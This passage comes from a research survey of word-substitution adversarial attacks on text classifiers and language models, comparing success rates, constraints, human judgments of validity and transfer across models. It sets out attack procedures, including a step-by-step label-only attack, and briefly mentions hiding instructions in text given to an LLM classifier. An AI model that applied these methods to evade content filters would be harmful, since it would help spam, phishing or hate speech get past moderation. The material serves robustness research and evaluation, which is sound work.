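|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour | 11.1 (5) | 27.0 (9) | 55.5 (13) |
| Random neighbour | 11.5 (5) | 33.6 (9) | 68.3 (12) |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3 (5) | 36.1 (8) | 78.3 (11) |
| Random, repeated | 17.3 (15) | 63.9 (18) | 98.7 (16) |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0 (30) | 78.8 (68) | 99.8 (148) |
| Plain greedy | 20.6 (35) | 84.6 (209) | 100.0 (1,112) |
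| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 (175) | 90.2 (933) | 100.0 (2,504) |

Under strict constraints, the repeated random attack matched deletion ranking while using half the queries. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, words in the vocabulary have 0.72 neighbours on average. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so nearly three quarters of the words must have none. This leaves so few possible substitutions that a clever search can do little better than a random one. For example, if five words in a 20-word sentence have three neighbours each, there are only 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 altered texts, compared with 3.66 × 10^15 if all 20 words have five candidates each.

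Without constraints, almost any search succeeds because there are so many ways to fool the model. Berger and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are too easy and their constraints too strict for useful research on search methods.

The results in the lax setting weaken that conclusion. Beam search's success rate was 26 percentage points higher than the repeated random attack's, and it changed about half as many words, 14.3% compared with 27.9%. A better search can make a large difference when an attack has many options but most of them fail. The success rates were closer on SNLI, 90.1% for beam search and 84.5% for the random attack, probably because SNLI's texts are so short.

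Attacks also succeeded more often with poorer synonyms. Without constraints, always choosing the farthest neighbour gave a success rate 23 percentage points higher than always choosing the closest.

### Comparisons that include BERT-Attack

Yoo and colleagues did not test BERT's predictions as a source of candidates. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran TextAttack's versions of three of the five attacks against BERT. They then required every replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings. The Yelp reviews they used had fewer than 80 words.

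| Attack | AG News, own constraints (%) | AG News, shared minimum (%) | Yelp, own constraints (%) | Yelp, shared minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| PWWS | 65.0 | 16.4 | 92.2 | 33.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 20.7 | 93.5 | 49.5 |

The shared minimum favours TextFooler, which takes its candidates from these embeddings and already applied the same threshold. Because each word has only one vector, the test can also reject a WordNet synonym or a BERT prediction that fits the sentence. Even so, BERT-Attack's fall from 79% to 21% on AG News means most of its successes depended on words the embeddings place far from the originals.

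*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used limits that favour TextFooler less. Every attack could use at most 50 candidates per word and had to keep a USE similarity of at least 0.84. On AG News, each attack could change at most 30% of the words and submit at most 50 queries per word in the text. TextFooler fooled BERT on 79.6% of the AG News items with 317 queries, and BERT-Attack fooled it on 71.0% with 339.

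The CLARE paper also gave both attacks the same sentence filter, but found the opposite result on AG News. The two attacks search in nearly the same way, so these tests mainly compare their candidates. Neither source of candidates is clearly better, and the choice of filter can determine which attack performs better.

Li, Xu and colleagues left the genetic and swarm attacks out of their main tests because both were slow and did poorly under the query limit. For an average AG News item of 44 words, that limit was 2,200 queries, less than half the number a full run of the genetic attack can use.

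### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on ranking has aimed to reduce queries. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) compared ways of finding influential words, always taking replacements from WordNet. They attacked six models, including Llama 3, on up to four datasets.

An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn instead of deleting one word at a time. It keeps the half whose deletion lowers the true label's probability more and repeats the process on that half until one word is left. Belde and colleagues' best method uses this halving search to find the most influential sentence, then tests its words one by one.

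Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Belde and colleagues' method succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews with 362 queries. Word-by-word deletion succeeded on 99% with 425, so the method used 15% fewer queries. They report reductions of up to 25.82%, but their example, a fall from 484 to 362 queries, compares the method with BinarySelect. Against Llama 3, the method used more queries than word-by-word deletion (454 compared with 430) and had a slightly lower success rate (97% compared with 98%).

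For most of the models, success rates on IMDB hardly depended on the ranking. With GPT-2, however, word-by-word deletion succeeded 90% of the time, most of the new methods succeeded 98% or 99% of the time, and one combined method reached only 69%. Belde and colleagues' average query counts include only successful attacks.

Other recent studies still compare attacks with different constraints, as Singh and colleagues did with GAversary. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting altered texts, tests it against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. TextFooler and TFAdjusted are the most informative pair to compare because they share a search method and a source of candidates, so any difference in a detector's performance against them must come from the constraints.

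## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning and read naturally

An attack's success rate depends largely on its constraints, so the rate means little unless those constraints exclude bad texts. Morris and colleagues use a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show different ways an altered text can fail. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact, while changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar but leaves the meaning clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is acceptable informal English, but a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with it.

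The original label can still be correct even when a substitution changes the meaning of a sentence. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, give an example in which a reviewer calls a film one of the "dullest" ever. The particle-swarm attack changed the word to "deepest", which comes close to reversing the remark. Readers of the altered review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, 1 out of 5, presumably because the rest of it was just as hostile. They also found it natural, at 4.3 out of 5. A substitution can also keep the meaning but sound unnatural, as in the earlier example of "why" and "wherefore".

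### Asking readers about the changes

Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler's attacks on BERT and the genetic attack's on an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and showed each to ten Mechanical Turk workers beside its original, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a text, so a single worker's rating is unreliable.

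LanguageTool, a free program that checks grammar with thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 texts, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and errors like "i can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

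In a third test, workers saw original MR sentences mixed with ones altered by TextFooler and tried to tell which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered sentences and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgement. They first showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine between word vectors at 0.9, which allows an angle of up to 26 degrees instead of TextFooler's 60. With that limit, they generated texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 from each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They measured sentence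 similarity with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, not USE, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.88.

TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these two thresholds and a rule that LanguageTool must find no new errors. Its texts scored 4.06 for meaning on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, compared with 3.41, 3.05 and 3.37 for TextFooler. Workers' accuracy at telling altered sentences from originals fell to 58.8%. The table shows the percentage of attacks that fooled BERT, including when Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time.

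| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The word threshold matters most by far. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than TextFooler, even though every text still had to pass the sentence threshold of 0.98. So on long reviews, even a very high sentence-similarity threshold hardly restricts the attack.

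Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. But the low success rates don't measure how many valid adversarial texts exist, because a threshold that is right on average also removes good substitutes. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, most words have no permitted neighbour. In a random sample of ten MR reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT on nine and TFAdjusted on one. One of the successes that TFAdjusted lost changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. TFAdjusted's one success changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", which is odd English but better than TextFooler's "clever smithereens".

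### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked people about single substitutions instead of whole texts. They used TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE to attack BERT models trained on AG News and Yelp. For each attack, they collected 100 word pairs and another 100 substitutions that they showed in a fragment of about 11 words, with the change highlighted. Workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

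| Attack | Words alone, average | Words alone, above 5 (%) | In context, average | In context, above 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0 | 1.85 | 3 |

The PWWS substitutes did nearly as well as TextFooler's when judged in isolation but much worse in context, as one would expect if WordNet often supplies synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. BAE did worst, although its sentence filter was the strictest of the four, requiring a USE cosine similarity of at least 0.936 in this test.

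Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts were valid. They counted a text as valid only if each of its substitutions would score above a chosen threshold. If q is the share of substitutions that do, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler at a threshold of 5, the chance q that a single change is valid is 0.24. A text with two changes therefore has about a 6% chance of being valid, and a text with three just over 1%. When these chances are weighted by the number of changes each attack makes, the estimated share of valid texts is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

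The formula assumes that good and bad substitutions are spread evenly over the texts. If instead a quarter of the texts contained only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, q would be 0.25, and 25% of the texts would be valid however many words the attack had changed. The real distribution is probably between these two cases, since some texts are easier to alter well than others. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is too generous, because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. Nobody has checked the estimate by having people rate the same texts as a whole.

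Hauser and colleagues have stronger evidence about the constraints. TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new text with the previous version. When they made it compare each text with the original instead, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. The filter had almost no effect in its original form, since removing it altogether raised the success rate only to 88.8% on AG News and 91.4% on Yelp.

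Hauser and colleagues also argue that the attacks work largely by giving the model unfamiliar input. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times in the training data, and its median replacement 18 times. To test this idea, they built a defence with two steps:

1. During training, find the most important words of each text, up to 40% of it, and replace them with neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. Favour the more distant neighbours, as the attacks do, and train on both versions of the text.
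2. When classifying a text, make eight copies, replace a random 40% of the words in each with neighbours, leaving stop words alone, and add up the model's outputs.

The first step alone reduced TextFooler's success rate to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp. With both steps, it fell to 3.9% and 4.4%, and the model lost less than one point of accuracy on unaltered texts. The lower figures overstate the protection, though, because TextFooler attacked the model without the second step, and Hauser and colleagues then applied that step to the finished texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and could search for texts that still fool it after the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such an attack to remain difficult.

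### Why the filters miss bad substitutes

Chiang and Lee traced the problem to the candidate replacements. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of AG News items, they looked up 30 candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings and from BERT, and sorted them using WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the same word | Antonym | None of these |
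|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |

BERT-Attack leaves the word visible and BAE hides it, although Chiang and Lee describe them the other way round. By this count, even the best source offers one true synonym for every four or five words. The standard is strict, since WordNet has no synonyms for many words, and no one rated the candidates in the last column. BERT's suggestions did better in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used substitutes that people had proposed. Still, most candidates are clearly unsuitable, so the quality of the altered text depends on the filters.

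Chiang and Lee tested how well a filter based on word-vector similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of word. A perfect filter would score 1 and a random one about 0.5. The filter scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. The vector for "films" is closer to the vector for "film" than a real synonym's is, so a higher similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word over synonyms. This explains why TFAdjusted often just changes a word's ending.

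The grammar check fails to catch many of those changes. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found only 0.97 errors per sentence. TFAdjusted therefore adds no grammatical errors only by the measure it uses as a filter. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while readers who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

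Sentence encoders distinguish good substitutions from bad ones even less well. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words of a news item, using one kind of replacement at a time, and measured the USE similarity to the original in a window around the change. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, while attacks typically set the minimum at about 0.85 or less. The scores were higher when the whole text was compared instead of a window. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacked sentence encoders by searching for antonym swaps that keep the similarity as high as possible.

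USE scores partly agree with human judgment. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a substitution if the USE score was high, and *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) found that average USE scores generally agreed with human ratings of whole attacks. The score can separate a mild attack from one that produces nonsense, but it is a poor test of whether one particular word may replace another.

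Perplexity measures only fluency, and replacing "good" with "bad" can change a sentence's meaning without making it less fluent. In the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, BERT-Attack's texts had much lower perplexity than TextFooler's on AG News. Yet the workers in Hauser and colleagues' study thought BERT-Attack's substitutions preserved meaning less well than TextFooler's, and the participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey found the two attacks' texts suspicious about equally often. Scores from language models can still be useful for measuring fluency. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English, but it classified incoherent sentences as acceptable. A length-adjusted probability from XLNet, another language model, agreed well with human ratings.

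Despite these limits, similarity and perplexity remain common measures of quality. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), a word-substitution attack on large language models, reports both.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare two texts directly. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to propose the substitutes, and both people and GPT-4 rated the resulting texts well above those from earlier attacks. This is some evidence that GPT-4 can rank attacks as people do, but ranking attacks is easier than deciding whether a given text is valid.

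*perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewrites questions to test models. Llama-3.3-70B judged three times whether each of 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. The repetition adds little, because the model ran at temperature zero, where it gives nearly the same answer every time. The study also measured edit distance, the share of characters that changed, to check that the judge was not just approving near-identical texts. The median was 0.13 for character-level changes and up to 0.52 for full rewrites, and the judge still accepted most of these texts.

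That check suits rewriting better than word substitution, where the main danger is that a small edit changes the meaning a lot. Testing whether a judge catches such edits would require pairs of texts that differ by one antonym or one wrong-sense synonym, like those Chiang and Lee used to test USE.

### More favourable results

Xu and colleagues compared TextFooler with five attacks that use the model's gradients. They had people judge the three best attacks on Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, with 50 texts per attack at each level of strength. TextFooler did best overall and was the only one to produce good paraphrases. At the stronger level, readers found its texts slightly more fluent than the originals. Xu and colleagues still conclude that all the attacks succeed partly by changing the sentiment of the reviews.

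The TextFooler they tested was much milder than the standard version. It could change at most seven words, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 73.6%, a success rate of 24%. Jin and colleagues' version succeeded on more than 90% of Yelp reviews. An attack that fails on three quarters of the texts succeeds on the easiest ones, which need the fewest changes. The good ratings therefore show that TextFooler can produce good texts, but not that most of its published successes are good.

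*PromptRobust* (2023), which alters the instructions given to large language models, reports a similarly good result. Five volunteers compared altered prompts with the originals and judged that at least 85% kept their meaning. Here too, the researchers had first tuned the attacks to preserve meaning.

Independent tests of whether altered film reviews keep their label also favour TextFooler. Mozes and colleagues attacked a RoBERTa model on 170 IMDB reviews, and about three or four people then rated the sentiment of each altered review. They also asked 43 crowd workers to fool the model by hand. The workers could only replace single words, saw the model's response after each change, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar.

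| Attack | Success (%) | Successes that kept the sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 |
| Genetic, faster variant | 38.2 | 86 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0 | 82 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 |

Without instructions to keep the meaning, the workers changed the model's prediction on 86% of reviews. With those instructions, the rate fell to 49%, and in two fifths of those successes readers no longer saw the original sentiment. This may be because people find it hard to fool a model with truly equivalent substitutions, or because paid workers cared more about changing the prediction than about the instructions. The workers needed far fewer queries per valid success, 11 against 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for particle swarm, but their count excludes the queries used to compute the word-importance scores they were shown.

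TextFooler did worse on a task that depends on exact meaning. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020), who present a rival attack in *AdvExpander*, had workers label 200 texts from IMDB and 200 pairs of questions from Quora. For each pair, the workers decided whether the two questions meant the same thing. The workers' accuracy on IMDB was 88.0% on the originals and 84.0% on TextFooler's versions. On the question pairs, it fell from 85.0% to 71.5%. One substitution changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer", which would hardly matter in a film review.

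The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers all five attacks, but it uses the faster variant of the genetic attack instead of the 2018 original. Participants read reviews, each at most 50 words long, that had fooled a DistilBERT model.

| Texts | Correct label (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | New grammar errors (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8 | 21.4 | – | – |
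| Genetic, faster variant | 84.2 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5 | 68.5 | 39.1 | 1.99 |

Readers were not significantly less accurate at labelling texts altered by TextFooler or the faster genetic variant than at labelling the originals. Their accuracy on particle-swarm texts was 63.5%, which is poor because guessing between two labels would give 50%. This result is also evidence against the candidate words from HowNet, although in Zang and colleagues' own study the texts altered with them had seemed no less valid than those from other attacks.

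Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with a wide range of modification rates, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts made up a larger share of their sample than of an attack's normal output. Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes, which favored the faster genetic variant because it changes at most 20% of the words. The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label.

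Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues were very probably more suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the opposite, very probably because they misread the answers to their questionnaire. It asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. On that reading, participants suspected 45% of the altered texts they considered grammatical and 73% of those they considered ungrammatical, as one would expect.

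### Why the studies disagree

Four studies asked people to rate how well TextFooler preserves meaning, each on a different scale. The table converts their average ratings so that 0 is the lowest possible rating and 1 the highest.

| Study | What the judges saw | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whole sentences | Whether the two were similar | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whole texts, changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserved the meaning | 0.57 |
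| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whole short reviews | Whether the altered text preserved the meaning | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Fragments, one change highlighted | Whether the change preserved the meaning | 0.41 |

The wording of the question probably accounts for much of the gap between the first row and the rest, since people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. Even a carefully worded question can be misunderstood. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fitted, so the researchers added a note to explain the question.

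The results also depend on whether people judge whole texts or single words. Someone who compares two whole reviews can overlook or forgive a bad word, while someone shown a fragment with one word highlighted judges only that word. Hauser and colleagues' formula then makes the test much harder, since one bad word out of ten is enough to make a text invalid.

A longer text is more likely to keep its label after word substitutions, which helps explain why 93% of TextFooler's IMDB texts kept their sentiment. Length does less to preserve meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked about the changes themselves, the long IMDB reviews scored almost the same as the short MR sentences.

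Results also depend on how a study treats doubtful cases. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built from attacks on several language tasks, kept an altered text only if annotators agreed on the original label. This rule excluded more than 85% of the texts from most attacks, and no attack's success rate was above 11% after filtering. Some of the excluded texts were only ambiguous, and a majority vote would have kept them.

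### What an attacker needs

Arguably, an attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning exactly. A spammer needs a message to get past the filter and still work as spam, even if some of the meaning changes. The attacks do much better by this standard. TextFooler fooled BERT on 86.6% of the MR sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the original label. If both rates applied to the same texts, about 74% of attacks would succeed and keep the label, compared with 10.6% for TFAdjusted. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different models and partly different datasets, and it applies only to sentiment.

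The reply is also right about some readers. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally copied document that someone has altered to evade detection. These readers know about the alterations and don't mind. Ordinary readers would probably notice less than the survey participants, who knew that some of the texts were altered and were looking for signs of it. The suspicion rates in the table are therefore likely too high for everyday reading.

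But many attacks on text must also work on a human reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a phishing email in strange English may pass the filter but fail to deceive its recipient, and that hate speech which no longer reads as hateful has lost its purpose. A human moderator who checks a sample of messages would also have a good chance of spotting the altered ones. The attacker therefore needs a text that readers still label correctly and that sounds natural, and no study here reports how often a single text met both conditions.

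A researcher testing whether a classifier makes mistakes needs the correct label to stay the same after the text is altered, but it hardly matters whether the text looks suspicious. In sentiment classification, most of TextFooler's successes are real mistakes by the model, even if many of the altered texts are bad paraphrases. In entailment or question comparison, a slight change of meaning can change the right answer, so the published success rates for those tasks need a larger correction.

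## How success varies across model types, from recurrent networks to large language models

Researchers have tested these attacks mainly on BERT. The CNNs and LSTMs that came before it were easier to fool. Large language models can classify text from a prompt alone, and their resistance to the attacks varies widely from test to test.

### CNNs, LSTMs and BERT

Apart from ready-made word vectors, the CNNs and LSTMs learned only from each task's training data, while BERT had already been trained on a very large body of text. The table gives TextFooler's success rates in per cent, calculated from the accuracies Jin and colleagues report, with the average number of queries in brackets.

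| Dataset | Word CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.4 (123) | 96.2 (126) | 86.6 (166) |
| IMDB | 100.0 (524) | 99.7 (666) | 85.0 (1,134) |
| Yelp | 98.8 (487) | 97.8 (629) | 93.2 (827) |
| AG News | 98.4 (228) | 95.8 (273) | 86.7 (357) |

Besides failing more often against BERT, TextFooler needed more queries, about twice as many as against the CNN on IMDB.

Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack against an LSTM, the older entailment model ESIM, and BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as the usual BERT-base. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the percentage of words changed in brackets.

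| Dataset | LSTM or ESIM | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.6 (2.7) | 87.5 (4.4) | 87.4 (2.9) |
| Yelp | 98.9 (4.7) | 94.7 (4.1) | 91.6 (4.1) |
| MultiNLI | 87.4 (21.7) | 90.7 (8.8) | 84.7 (7.4) |

BERT-large has more parameters than BERT-base but was at most six points harder to fool, and no harder on IMDB. Li and colleagues call ESIM more robust on MultiNLI and suggest that this is because it encodes the two sentences separately. The attack had to change about three times as many words to fool ESIM as to fool BERT-large, but it succeeded slightly more often against ESIM.

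Pre-training can make models harder to fool or only make attacks need more search, depending on how close in meaning the substitutes have to be. With HowNet's loose substitutes, BERT mostly just took more search to fool. Zang and colleagues found that greedy search fooled a BiLSTM on 95.2% of IMDB reviews and BERT on 80.5%, while swarm search fooled them on 100% and 98.7%. Swarm search also nearly closed the gap on SST-2, and on SNLI it fooled BERT more often than the BiLSTM (78.9% compared with 73.4%).

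When Yoo and colleagues allowed only close synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings, more searching did not close the gap between an LSTM and BERT. Particle-swarm search fooled the LSTM on 39.0% of MR sentences but BERT on only 21.8%, and no other search did better against BERT. Pre-training therefore seems to have made BERT more robust to close synonyms.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who cannot query the victim model can attack a similar model instead and hope the altered texts fool the victim too. Jin et al., Li et al. and Zang et al. each tested this by giving texts that had fooled one model to other models. The table shows the range of the other models' accuracy on these texts, so lower figures mean that more of the texts fooled them too.

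| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy of other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB | 75–90 |
| | SNLI | 49–68 |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 71–87 |
| | MultiNLI | 43–60 |
| Particle swarm | IMDB | 76–78 |
| | SST-2 | 58–65 |
| | SNLI | 47–60 |

Attacks on film reviews transferred poorly between models. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the CNN, only slightly below its 90.9% on unaltered reviews.

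Jin and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that texts made to fool BERT, their most accurate model, transfer best. Of the four older models, only ESIM did worse on texts aimed at BERT than on texts aimed at another older model. The figures do show that BERT was the hardest model to fool with texts made for another model.

Transfer is stronger for entailment partly because the texts are short. TextFooler changed 18.5% of the words in SNLI hypotheses to fool BERT, compared with 6.1% in IMDB reviews, and larger changes are more likely to affect other models too. The SST-2 results fit this explanation, since SST-2 is a sentiment task like IMDB but uses single sentences, and its adversarial examples transferred nearly as well as those from SNLI.

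Entailment models can also use the words that a premise and hypothesis share. Replacing a shared word removes that clue for every model, and it seems to have done the same for the human judges of BERT-Attack's texts.

Some substitutions also change the correct label, as in the earlier example of "kid" and "girl". Every good model should then change its answer, but a transfer test counts these correct answers as errors.

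This problem also affects sentiment. Zang and colleagues used the particle-swarm attack to alter SST-2 sentences to fool a BiLSTM. BERT gave the original label to 64.7% of the altered sentences, and human readers gave it to only 70.5% of a sample of them. For the genetic attack, BERT agreed with the original label more often than the readers did (70.6% compared with 65.5%). Much of the apparent transfer on short texts may therefore come from sentences that no longer have their original sentiment.

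*SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack designed for transfer. On IMDB, its success rates against BERT, an LSTM and a CNN were close to 100%, which was 34 to 54 percentage points above the next-best method. On AG News, its lead was 13 to 18 points. It also did better than earlier methods against Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5. If these results hold up, the older attacks transferred poorly on film reviews because of their own limitations, not because of a limit on transfer in general.

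### What changes when the victim is a prompted language model

A prompted language model writes its answer as text, and a program matches that answer to one of the labels. The service running the model may not return probabilities, and without them the three greedy attacks cannot rank words and the genetic and particle-swarm attacks cannot compute fitness scores.

Queries also cost more. At its average query count for an IMDB review, TextFooler would send a commercial service more than a thousand paid requests, nearly all for versions of the same text.

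The answer may also vary from one run to the next, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. If a model gives two labels nearly equal probability, its answer can change without any substitution, and this may be counted as a successful attack.

Attackers can also alter the instruction in a large language model's prompt, as *PromptRobust* did in 2023. Normally, though, the classifier's owner writes the instruction, and an outside attacker controls only the text to be classified. The attacker can still hide a new instruction in that text, but doing so changes the text's meaning.

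Older benchmarks provide little evidence about these conditions. *Adversarial GLUE* is a fixed collection of adversarial examples from 2021, so running a newer model on it measures whether those examples transfer, not how well the model withstands an attack aimed at it. PromptBench, a library for testing language models, runs new attacks against the model being tested. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) used it to run TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but the largest model tested, Flan-T5, had only 250 million parameters.

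### Attacks that see only the label

In 2020, Maheshwary and colleagues showed that an attack can do without probabilities by working backwards. It first makes a text that fools the model, however clumsily, and then improves it while checking that the label stays wrong:

1. Pick 30% of the words at random. Replace them one at a time with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings that have the same part of speech, and stop when the label changes. If it never does, the attack fails.
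2. Put each original word back on its own, and note which of these texts still fool the model. Rank these words by how similar their restoration makes the text to the original, then restore them in that order for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Run a genetic algorithm on the result. Every text in the population must fool the model, and fitness is USE similarity to the original text.

In the last step, mutation picks a changed word and tries to restore the original word. If that would bring back the correct label, the attack instead tries all the word's synonyms and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while still fooling the model. Crossover works as in the 2018 genetic attack, but the attack discards any child that does not fool the model.

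The table shows how the texts that fooled BERT improved at each step.

| After | IMDB words changed (%) | IMDB similarity | SNLI words changed (%) | SNLI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 20.1 | 0.60 | 34.6 | 0.22 |
| Restoring words | 6.0 | 0.80 | 21.0 | 0.26 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.1 | 0.89 | 16.7 | 0.45 |

Restoring words did most of the work on IMDB. On SNLI, the genetic algorithm contributed most of the gain in similarity.

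The attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 1.1% on IMDB and 7.4% on MR, compared with 13.6% and 11.5% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words, although it had less information. But it can need many queries, because each changed word may mutate up to 25 times, and each mutation can test the original word and up to 50 synonyms. A text with three changed words can therefore take up to 3,825 queries for mutation alone.

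Differences between model types almost disappeared under this attack. Accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.2% for the LSTM and 0.0% for the CNN, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell to between 5.1% and 5.9% for all three victim models. Its adversarial texts transferred to other models about as well as TextFooler's, leaving those models with 74% to 87% accuracy on IMDB.

Some of the successes are not real errors, because the substitution changes the correct answer. In one published example, the premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the hypothesis is that a 90-minute journey could lead to them. The attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis, and BERT switched from entailment to neutral, which is the right answer for the new hypothesis.

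### Language models under small query limits

Two studies from 2026 attacked language models using only the labels the models returned. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allowed 100 queries per text. Their attack looks for a small set of words that keeps the classifier's label the same even when other words are hidden. To test a set, it hides other words at random and counts how often the label stays the same. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the set was "great" and "character". The attack then replaces the words in the set with neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.

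The table gives its success rates in per cent. "Prompted" models received only an instruction, while "fine-tuned" ones had further training on the task.

| Victim model | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
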